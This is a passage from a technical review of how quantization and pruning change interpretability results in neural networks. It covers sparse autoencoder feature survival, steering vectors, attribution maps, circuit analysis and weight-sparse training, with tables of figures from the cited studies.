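The choice of layer matters even more. In the same six-bit Pythia model, 99.95% of features survived in the layer two before, probably because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Duan used only the simplest kind of rounding, so these percentages do not apply to models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ at the same number of bits.

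### Why weak features suffer most

Duan found that a few statistics from the original model predict which features will survive at six bits. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, the predictor ranked them correctly 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. A feature's peak activation was the most informative single statistic. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, and 92% in the highest quarter did.

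A simple calculation shows why strength should matter. Suppose rounding adds random noise to a feature's activation. If the original activation has standard deviation a and the noise has standard deviation n, the correlation between the old and new activations is

r = 1 / √(1 + (n/a)²).

The correlation r is 0.97 when the noise is a quarter as large as the signal, 0.89 when it is half as large, 0.71 when they are equal, and 0.45 when the noise is twice as large. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, so a feature with r = 0.97 at seven bits would fall to 0.89 at six, 0.71 at five and 0.45 at four. Gemma's average correlations at those bit widths were 0.94, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.49, so this crude model fits fairly well. A feature with a weaker signal would fall below 0.9 one or two bits earlier.

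Duan found that features active more often were somewhat more likely to degrade under quantization. By contrast, theory suggests that rare features are the most fragile under private training. But Duan's analysis left out every feature active on fewer than one token in a thousand, which make up 56% of Gemma's dictionary and 83% of Pythia's, so the effect of quantization on the rarest features is unknown.

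Duan also pruned both models by setting the smallest 17% or so of their weights to zero, which raised perplexity about as much as six-bit rounding did. The two methods harmed largely the same features. In Gemma, 61% of features failed to survive pruning and 49% failed to survive rounding. The overlap between these groups (shared features divided by all features in either group) was 0.79, compared with about 0.37 for random groups of the same sizes. Because 0.79 is about the highest overlap possible for groups of these sizes, almost every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. In Pythia, the overlap was 0.86.

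This suggests that a feature's vulnerability depends more on its strength than on how the developer compresses the model. Adding random noise of similar size directly to the activations would be a useful control. If the same features degraded again, their weakness would be enough to explain the overlap.

### Damaged features or an outdated tool

Duan used only the old SAE, so the low correlations could reflect real damage to features or just a small shift in their directions. Gupte and colleagues compared old and new SAEs, but only for pruned models.

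Even a real change in a feature doesn't necessarily make it harder to understand. If a feature for legal terms now responds to a slightly different set of legal terms, its correlation with the original falls, but an analyst could label it just as easily.

Steering experiments suggest that quantization changes at least some directions very little. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. Like the refusal direction, this vector is often computed as the difference between two average activations. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed vectors this way separately for the original, eight-bit and four-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One vector made the text more positive or negative, and another made the model's reasoning longer or shorter. The eight-bit vectors had cosine similarities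 of 0.989 to 0.998 with the originals, and the four-bit vectors 0.945 to 0.990. The angle from the original was therefore at most about 9 degrees at eight bits and 19 degrees at four bits, whereas unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

The vectors changed little even where the model got much worse. Four-bit rounding reduced Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. Performance is therefore a poor guide to internal changes, because it can fall while a behavioural direction stays nearly the same, or hold steady while features become less distinct.

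Bhandari and Wade always steered each version of a model with its own vector. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether steering fitted to the original model still reduces toxic text in four-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Besides a single vector, Makarov used steering maps, which group activations into clusters and push each activation mainly according to the clusters nearest to it. Maps fitted to the original models worked about as well as maps refitted to the four-bit versions. Reusing the original maps caused no statistically significant increase in toxicity, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 14% of the toxicity that remained after steering with a single vector. If the relevant directions had moved far, refitting should have made more difference.

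This is compatible with the finding that only 12.4% of features survive in the same Gemma model at four bits. A steering vector is an average over many texts, so random errors in individual activations mostly cancel, whereas Duan's correlation includes the error on every token. Toxicity and sentiment are also broad properties that probably have strong signals. Finally, both steering experiments used NF4, which is less crude than round-to-nearest.

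Rounding may mostly add noise to the activations while leaving feature directions roughly unchanged, which would explain all these results. A new SAE would then recover little, because it can follow a direction that has moved but cannot remove noise. Monitors that depend on a weak feature at single tokens would be at much greater risk than steering vectors for broad behaviours. This is still a guess about SAE features, since neither steering experiment used them and Duan did not test whether the degraded features still affect the model's output in the same way.

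### Stable neuron counts

Simple statistics on neurons suggest milder effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used bitsandbytes to quantize six language models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. They thought rounding might create more *dead* neurons. In OPT-6.7B, the only model with ReLUs, they counted a neuron as dead if its activation was zero for every input in the dataset. In the other models, they counted it as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

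They also counted *salient* neurons, whose attribution was more than 80% of the highest neuron's, and pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8.

| Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons, OPT-6.7B, first layer | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% |
| Dead neurons, Phi-2, first layer | 21.51% | 21.52% | 21.46% |
| Salient neurons, Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
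| Salient neurons, Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |
| Correlated pairs, Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Correlated pairs, Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

The share of dead neurons hardly changed. The other two counts rose in some models and fell in others, and eight-bit quantization sometimes had a larger effect than four-bit. Salience is relative, so the number of salient neurons can fall simply because the top neuron's attribution has risen. Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantization has no effect drastic enough to discourage its use.

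The number of dead neurons is an insensitive measure of change, though. In eight-bit Phi-2, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell by 17%, while the share of dead neurons in the first layer rose by 0.01 percentage points. Many dead neurons probably have inputs far below zero, where small rounding errors cannot activate them. A live neuron would have to stop activating on every input to be counted as dead. The total would also stay the same if ten neurons died and ten others became active again.

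Quantization can change features even when no neuron is close to dead, because a feature usually depends on several neurons. Suppose a model represents a feature as the difference between two neurons' activations, 3.0 and 2.8, so the feature's strength is 0.2. If rounding changes both activations to 2.9, the feature disappears, although each activation has changed by less than 4% and both neurons are still strongly active. An SAE would detect this loss, which a count of dead neurons would miss.

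### Factual recall

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that help a model recall particular facts. They quantized Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, and estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the right answer. They used the lowest contribution among the original model's top 300 neurons as a threshold, and counted how many neurons in the quantized model reached it.

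Fewer did, and the decline was largest in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the total contribution of those layers also fell. In Llama3-8B, contributions fell in the middle and later layers but rose at the very end.

The researchers conclude that quantization degrades information in the late layers. However, they examined four types of fact for which accuracy had already fallen noticeably. When a model gives the right answer less often, its neurons will almost inevitably contribute less to that answer. The decline also appears in the neurons that produce the answer, but the error may have begun earlier, because rounding in an earlier layer could give those neurons a poorer input.

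Two-step questions show more precisely where recall fails. To name the capital of the country where Mozart was born, a model first has to identify the country. Quantization reduced accuracy by up to 30% on the first step, but by only about 4% on average on the second. Models that were worse at the first step were usually worse at the whole question. But the results varied between models and methods, and quantization occasionally improved recall.

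Gupta and colleagues found that the rest of a model can partly compensate for quantized attention heads, so unchanged accuracy would also not prove that the components behind it are intact.

### Two ways to fail

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that two-bit models fail in a different way from four-bit models, not just more severely. They quantized four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly using GPTQ, and tested them on facts such as birthplaces and capitals. At four bits, Llama-3.1-8B got wrong 27% of the facts that the original model knew. The figure was about 12% for the other three models. At two bits, accuracy was zero.

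Their main analysis uses only the facts that the four-bit model had lost. The figures below are approximate.

| Compared with the original model | Four bits | Two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of MLP outputs (cosine) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Similarity of the 50 main activation directions | above 0.8 | 0 |
| Alignment of the error with those directions | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The four-bit model still seemed to retrieve the right fact, but with too much noise. On a broader set of prompts, the right answer usually stayed among the model's top few predictions, whereas in the two-bit model it fell to a rank in the thousands. The two-bit model's most active 1% of MLP neurons also mostly differed from the original model's, with an overlap of only about 0.1.

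Zhou and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the quantized ones. At four bits, replacing the activation at the last token of the subject's name in an early layer made the right answer much more likely, so the later layers could still use the original activation. At two bits, this had almost no effect. When they ablated activations, the same tokens and layers mattered in the four-bit model as in the original, but the two-bit model showed no clear pattern.

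In Llama, keeping just the first two layers at eight bits recovered 68% of the answers lost at four bits. This probably overstates the repair somewhat, because the test used only facts the four-bit model had got wrong. Many of those misses were probably narrow, so almost any change to the rounding would have recovered some. No similar repair worked at two bits. Rounding only Llama's first two layers to two bits, with the other 30 intact, cut accuracy to 42% on facts both the original and four-bit versions knew.

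If a developer quantizes a model to four bits with a method like GPTQ, an analyst could therefore expect an account of where the original model looks up facts to remain a reasonable guide. At two bits, findings from the original model would no longer hold, and a new analysis would have little to explain because the model no longer does the task.

The high similarity at four bits does not necessarily contradict Duan's results. The 50 main directions account for over 90% of the activations' energy (their summed squares), so comparing them mostly measures strong signals. Thousands of weaker features could become less distinct without changing the score much. The cruder rounding in Duan's experiment must also account for some of the difference.

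### Attribution maps of quantized image networks

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) examined explanations of five image networks. They trained the networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, then quantized them to eight and four bits with GPFQ, which reduced accuracy only slightly. To explain the predictions, they used Grad-CAM maps and *LIME*, which changes parts of an image many times, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part contributed.

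The table gives the average correlation between the maps of the quantized and original networks.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG-19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

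The choice of network affected the explanation maps far more than the number of bits did. DenseNet-161's maps were almost the same at four bits as before quantization, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps changed drastically even at eight. Rabbi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' designs, such as DenseNet's many connections between layers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they studied only one network of each kind.

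Some of the changes in the LIME maps may come from LIME itself, which alters the image at random. Rabbi and colleagues do not report how well two LIME maps of the same unquantized network agree. Any such variation must have been small for DenseNet-161, but it could be larger for other networks. It is likely larger for MobileNet-V2, because that network's LIME maps were barely faithful even before quantization.

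To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the regions that a map ranked highest and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. They also started from a blurred image and restored the same regions to see how quickly confidence recovered. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall and recover quickly, so the score is the average confidence during restoration minus the average during removal.

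For Grad-CAM, quantization hardly affected this score in four of the networks. At four bits, the score fell from 0.368 to 0.364 in DenseNet-161 and rose from 0.243 to 0.291 in EfficientNet-B0, whose maps had changed most. LIME scores changed more, with the largest fall in VGG-19, from 0.425 to 0.336. New maps therefore explained the quantized networks about as well as the old maps had explained the originals. The main failure was in transferring old maps to the quantized networks, especially EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2.

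For images that a network classified correctly before quantization but not after, the Grad-CAM maps from the two versions were negatively correlated on average. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the quantized model shifts to different parts of the image when it makes these errors. But if each map explains its own model's answer, some negative correlation would be expected even if both models used the same regions. The network chooses between only two classes, steak and pizza, so evidence for one is evidence against the other, and maps for opposite answers should tend to be opposites.

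Rounding some layers may change a model's explanations more than rounding others. In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi quantized three image networks to four bits one layer at a time, starting from the input, and compared attribution maps after each step, using 500 ImageNet photographs. The error in the activations grew most in the middle or late layers, but rounding the early layers changed the maps most. Of the three attribution methods tested, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, produced the maps that changed least.

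Chung and colleagues suggest keeping early layers at higher precision, which also helped Llama recover lost facts. But their procedure always rounded the early layers first, when the map was still close to the original, so the map had less similarity left to lose by the time they rounded the later layers. Rounding each layer alone, or starting from the output, would show how much the order matters.

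### Models' explanations of their own answers

Language models can also explain their answers in words. This requires no access to their internals, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. The models either gave reasons for an answer or wrote a *counterfactual*, a slightly edited version of the question that should change the answer.

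After quantization, automatic measures of explanation quality fell by up to 4.4% on average, and measures of faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Explanations from larger models stayed more faithful. No quantization method was consistently best, and four-bit models sometimes gave better explanations than eight-bit ones.

People noticed a somewhat larger decline. When 48 native English speakers rated explanations from three Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence, quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%. Language models that rated the same explanations mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the human ones. A developer who relied on an automated judge could therefore miss the decline.

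However, the participants could judge only how an explanation read, and a fluent explanation can misdescribe the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately in two ways. They added a hint that biased the model towards a particular answer and checked whether its explanation reflected the hint's influence. They also used CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

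The averages are modest, but some changes are very large. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Version | Faithful in the hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 92.0% | 0.820 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 41.8% | 0.895 |
| AWQ | 93.0% | 0.845 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 91.0% | 0.832 |

With four-bit GPTQ, the share of faithful explanations fell by more than half in the hint test, and about as steeply on two other datasets. Yet the same version had the highest CC-SHAP score in the table, so the two tests give conflicting evidence on whether its explanations became less faithful. No other quantized version of this model showed a similar drop, nor did the other Qwen models with four-bit GPTQ. The cause may therefore be a problem with this version rather than with four-bit storage in general.

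## Pruning a trained model

*Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to exactly zero, whereas quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A model with half its weights at zero is 50% *sparse*. Suitable hardware can skip the zeros and run the model faster. Since pruning removes connections that the model hardly needs, it might also make the rest easier to understand.

### Choosing which weights to remove

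*Magnitude pruning* removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs that the weights multiply, so it can delete a small weight that carries a very large signal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda, which measures the inputs on a small sample of text and gives each weight the score

|weight| × size of its input.

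Wanda then removes each neuron's lowest-scoring input weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also accounts for how the inputs vary together. This second-order information lets it adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of two inputs. The first input is 10 and has a weight of 0.2, and the second is 1 and has a weight of 0.5. The output is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Each pruning method has to remove one weight.

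| Method | Weight removed | Weight left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wanda | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| SparseGPT | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes that the second input is always a tenth of the first, so raising the remaining weight to 0.25 makes up for the loss exactly.

Inputs in large language models normally vary widely in size, and a few activations can be about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60% to 47% with magnitude pruning, but only to 54% with Wanda and 55% with SparseGPT. Larger models lose less accuracy, with LLaMA-65B falling from 67.0% to 66.7% when pruned with Wanda.

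### Removing whole heads and neurons

These methods remove individual weights and leave every neuron and attention head in place. *Structured* pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers, so the model becomes smaller and runs faster even on ordinary hardware. For an analyst, this resembles a permanent ablation. Parts of a known circuit may be gone, and the remaining parts may receive different inputs.

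*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small and its 26-head circuit for completing sentences with the right name, without retraining the model after pruning. The score is again the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

| Removed | Right name preferred | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
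| 50% of heads, by weight size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| 30% of MLP neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 30% of MLP neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |

Removing half of the heads by weight size deleted the name movers and left the model close to guessing. Removing MLP neurons left all 26 heads intact but reversed what the circuit did. One name mover gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. An analyst who only checked that the circuit's heads were still there would have missed the reversal.

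Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the deleted neurons supplied information about names and positions that the heads need. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they removed the neurons with the smallest or the largest weights, but removing neurons at random also made the model prefer the wrong name, so the reversal doesn't depend on this choice.

They also argue that perplexity doesn't detect the failure, because the most strongly reversed model scores better on it than a model with a milder problem. But any developer who saw a sixfold rise in perplexity would know that something was wrong, though not which behaviour had failed.

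### Concept detectors in pruned image classifiers

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, made the first direct test of how pruning affects interpretability. They considered three hypotheses:

- Pruning makes no difference until the network loses accuracy.
- Pruning helps, because unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function underneath.
- Pruning hurts, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its concepts into forms that people cannot recognise.

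They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights. After each round, they reset the other weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. They measured interpretability with network dissection, counting a unit as interpretable if its active regions overlapped the regions labelled with some concept by more than 5% (shared area divided by combined area).

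The number of interpretable units and the accuracy both stayed about the same until 83% of the weights had been pruned. Both then declined, and detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts. All three networks trained for the study showed this pattern, which supports the first hypothesis.

The labels transferred less well. After 89% of the weights were pruned, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still matched some concept, and about 70% of those matched the same one as before, so about 56% of the old labels were still right. Retraining may explain some of this change. Frankle and Bau did not check how many labels would stay the same if they retrained the full network from the same early point.

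Network dissection can only detect concepts that someone has labelled and that match a single unit. It also ignores the connections between units that pruning removes. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that sparse weights can make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse without making individual neurons any clearer.

A later test with a different measure also found no effect on individual units. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) used Zimmermann and colleagues' automated rating and found a correlation of 0.09 between the share of weights removed and the interpretability score.

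### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning simplifies the connections between units. Zhang pruned a vision transformer to 70% and 90% sparsity, fine-tuned it to recover accuracy, then searched for a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. A class circuit is a small set of *nodes* (neurons, parts of attention heads and other activations) that still reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node is fixed at its average value. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well.

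| Measure | Original | 70% sparse (Wanda) | 90% sparse (Wanda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in an average class circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of remaining weights in the circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The weights became more modular, splitting more cleanly into separate groups. The circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the original model's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. They had no fewer nodes, so an analyst would have just as many parts to explain.

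The slight increase in nodes may come from the method used to find circuits. Pruned models are more fragile under ablation, so a circuit may need extra nodes to keep working when the rest of the model is removed. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes with activations from other images instead of average activations, one 90%-sparse model no longer had clearly larger circuits. But none of the alternative settings made the pruned circuits clearly smaller. Language models trained with sparse weights from the start, by contrast, do have smaller circuits.

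Zhang also fine-tuned the original model without pruning it, a control that Frankle and Bau lacked. Zhang measured how well the most important neurons for a class separated it from other classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 in the 70%-sparse model, and 0.773 in the model that was only fine-tuned. Comparing only the original and pruned models would have made pruning seem responsible for a drop that fine-tuning can cause by itself.

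Circuits found before pruning still helped locate the damage. Zhang pruned the original model to 70% without fine-tuning, then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's old circuit. With Wanda pruning, this reversed 93% of the total loss in the classes' log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

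### Which SAE features survive

Most evidence on individual features in language models comes from SAEs. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new SAEs on original and pruned versions of three small models. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

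| Model and pruning | Perplexity, before and after | Features that survived | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64 → 822 | 67% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64 → 333 | 52% | 76% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 79% | 87% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 18 → 53 | 71% | 91% | 23% |
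| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 18 → 2,583 | 51% | 77% | 2% |

More features survived Wanda pruning than magnitude pruning, even in Gemma 3, where Wanda damaged the model's predictions more. Rarely active features survived far more often than frequently active ones. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequently active features depend on weights shared with many other features, so pruning is more likely to affect them.

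The SAEs' starting directions may be a simpler explanation for both the high survival rates and the advantage of rare features. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different seeds, at most 4% of the features matched. It would be strange if pruning half a model's weights changed its features less than changing the SAE's seed did. But for the comparisons in the table they used seed 0 as the reference, so the two SAEs in each comparison probably started from the same random directions. In this type of SAE, a feature learns mainly from inputs on which it is active. Rare features would therefore stay close to their starting directions and match across the two SAEs, whatever pruning had done to the model.

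Borobia and colleagues instead treat the 4% as a baseline which confirms that pruning has a real effect. Comparing the original and pruned models with different SAE seeds would test this. The SAEs were also trained on only 1.5 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million produced features that hardly matched those of a well-trained SAE.

Duan's experiments avoid the problem because they use one fixed SAE. Duan also found that frequent features were somewhat more fragile under quantization, which damaged largely the same features as pruning. But the experiments left out the rarest features, so it is still unclear whether rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones.

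Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features matter more to the model's predictions. They ablated the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the first group and 0.696 for the second, and the two averages were similarly close in the other models. They conclude that geometric survival does not predict causal importance.

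It's reasonable to treat a feature's direction and its importance separately, because the direction shows how the model stores the feature, while the importance depends on how much later layers use it. Pruning could leave the direction unchanged but delete the weights that later layers use to detect it.

However, this experiment is a poor test of the difference. To ablate a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction without that feature. In the original Gemma 3, the reconstruction misses about 37% of the variance, so using it changes the predictions regardless of which feature is removed. Only 64 of the 9,216 features are active on any given token, so removing one usually changes nothing further. Most of the 0.695 probably comes from reconstruction error, which would hide any difference between the groups. Subtracting the effect of the full reconstruction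 would give a fairer comparison.

### Reusing the original SAE

Training SAEs is expensive, so developers would like to keep using the original model's SAEs after pruning. Borobia and colleagues recommend this for models pruned with Wanda. In Gemma 3 at 50% sparsity, an SAE made for the original model left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well even when the model can barely predict text.

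The 2025 comparison by Gupte and colleagues used a wider range of tests. They pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then tested the old SAE, the old SAE with 25% of its weights pruned, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model. They measured reconstruction and *disentanglement*, which is how well someone can use the SAE to change one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, without changing others. The results below are for the main activations after layer 12.

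| Measure | Old SAE | Old SAE, pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Disentanglement: a city's country | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.642 |
| Disentanglement: a Nobel laureate's country of birth | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.632 |

Retraining improved reconstruction slightly but had mixed effects on disentanglement. For the MLP's output, the new SAE explained more of the variance (75% against 63%) but scored worse on all six disentanglement tests. This may be partly because it was trained less thoroughly than the old SAE, since reconstruction can look good long before the features settle.

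Gupte and colleagues recommend pruning the old SAE as a low-compute alternative to retraining. Pruning makes the SAE smaller, but the old SAE worked about as well without it.

These results don't show how much harm pruning itself did, because all three SAEs were tested on the pruned model. A follow-up, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), applies existing SAEs to four models before and after pruning. The researchers also explain why the pruning method matters by proving an upper limit on the SAE's reconstruction error that rises with the *perturbation energy*, the average squared change that pruning causes in a layer's output. In the two-weight example, the perturbation energy is 2² = 4 for magnitude pruning, 0.5² = 0.25 for Wanda and 0 for SparseGPT.

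The table gives averages over all layers of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity. Higher is better.

| Test of the old SAE | Original model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions preserve the model's predictions | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Ablating features removes a spurious correlation | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Ablating a concept's features affects only that concept | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

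With magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score fell by only 2%, while the other two scores fell by 36% and 71%. Someone who checked only reconstruction would have thought the SAE still worked, although ablating its features no longer had the intended effects. Even with Wanda, the third score fell by more than a quarter.

Magnitude pruning did worst, as the theory suggests, but SparseGPT did no better than Wanda even though it is designed to keep the perturbation energy lower. On average, the middle layers were affected most, perhaps because errors from earlier layers carry over into them. The three pruned models also differed in how well they predicted text, so some of the gap between methods may come from damage to the model rather than a poor fit between the model and the SAE.

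### Pruning a copy to explain one input

Pruning can also change attribution maps even when the model's answer stays correct. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the labelled object in 80% of correctly classified cases before pruning and 75% afterwards. Park and colleagues recommend penalising differences from the original maps during fine-tuning. But a map that misses the object may correctly show that the pruned network has come to rely on the background.

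Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) used pruning to improve attribution maps instead. Their method, *SPADE*, leaves the original model alone and prunes a temporary copy for each input:

1. Make many variants of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and hiding random parts.
2. Run them through the original model and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
3. In each layer of the copy, keep only a limited number of weights, chosen and adjusted to reproduce those outputs as closely as possible.
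4. Apply an ordinary attribution method to the copy.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things, but the image may contain only one of them. Pruning is meant to remove the connections for the others, which would otherwise add noise to the explanation.

An explanation of the pruned copy may not be true of the original, even when their outputs match. In the two-weight example, SparseGPT kept the output at 2.5 using only the first input. An attribution map of the pruned neuron would give the second input no importance, although it contributed 0.5 of the original output. SPADE can use SparseGPT for its pruning step, so it could make the same mistake whenever two parts of an image vary together.

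Soltani Moakhar and colleagues therefore tested the maps against the original model. They trained a ResNet-50 to misclassify images containing certain emoji, so they knew which pixels were responsible. The score for ranking those pixels above the rest, averaged over ten attribution methods, rose from 91.0% to 96.6% (chance is 50%).

However, they chose how heavily to prune each layer by maximising this kind of score. The method also keeps only the strongest connections, which suits a compact cue like an emoji, while evidence spread over a whole image might be more likely to disappear. A test on ordinary images partly addresses this concern. They added pixels to a blank image in the order given by each map and measured the original model's confidence. With a faster version of SPADE, the average score rose from 44.2% to 47.2%.

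LIME's score fell from 73.2% to 65.4%, though. LIME hides many parts of an image at once, and SPADE prunes the copy to match the original model only on the image and its variants. The copy may therefore behave differently on the heavily altered images that LIME uses. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, improved from 32.8% to 49.0%.

SPADE also changes the synthetic pictures that show what activates a neuron. In one study, 24 volunteers were shown pictures of what activated the neuron for one of two classes and asked which of two image regions activated that neuron. They chose the expected region 56.7% of the time with ordinary pictures and 69.8% with SPADE, partly because fewer people said they couldn't decide. Among those who did choose, agreement with the expected region rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. The expected region came from another attribution method applied to the original model,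 so these figures measure agreement between two explanations rather than accuracy.

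## Sparsity and penalties built into training

Pruning a finished model removes connections it already relies on, so the remaining weights have to compensate. A model that has only a few connections during training can learn to compute with those. This may be why pruned vision transformers needed as many parts per circuit as the original, while language models trained with sparse weights from the start have much smaller circuits.

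The word "sparse" can describe weights, activations or circuits. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes the three in his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Weights are sparse if most are zero, activations are sparse if each feature is active on few inputs, and circuits are sparse if each feature connects to few others.

Sparse weights, sparse activations and sparse connections between features do not guarantee one another. A neuron with only two incoming weights can be active on every input, and a neuron that is active on one input in a thousand may still take input from every neuron in the previous layer. Sparse weights mean few connections between neurons, but they make the connections between features sparse only if each neuron represents a single feature.

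### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and lowered the number kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to keep. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each point in the network.

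They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and extracted a circuit for each:

1. Attach an on/off switch to every *node*. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the model's main activations.
2. Fix each switched-off node at its average value over the training data.
3. Optimise the switches to find the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
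4. Count the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code, so worse overall performance does not explain the difference. The search ensures that a circuit is sufficient for its task. To check that it was also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely reduced performance.

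### Two circuits traced by hand

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron has a positive activation on any opening quotation mark.
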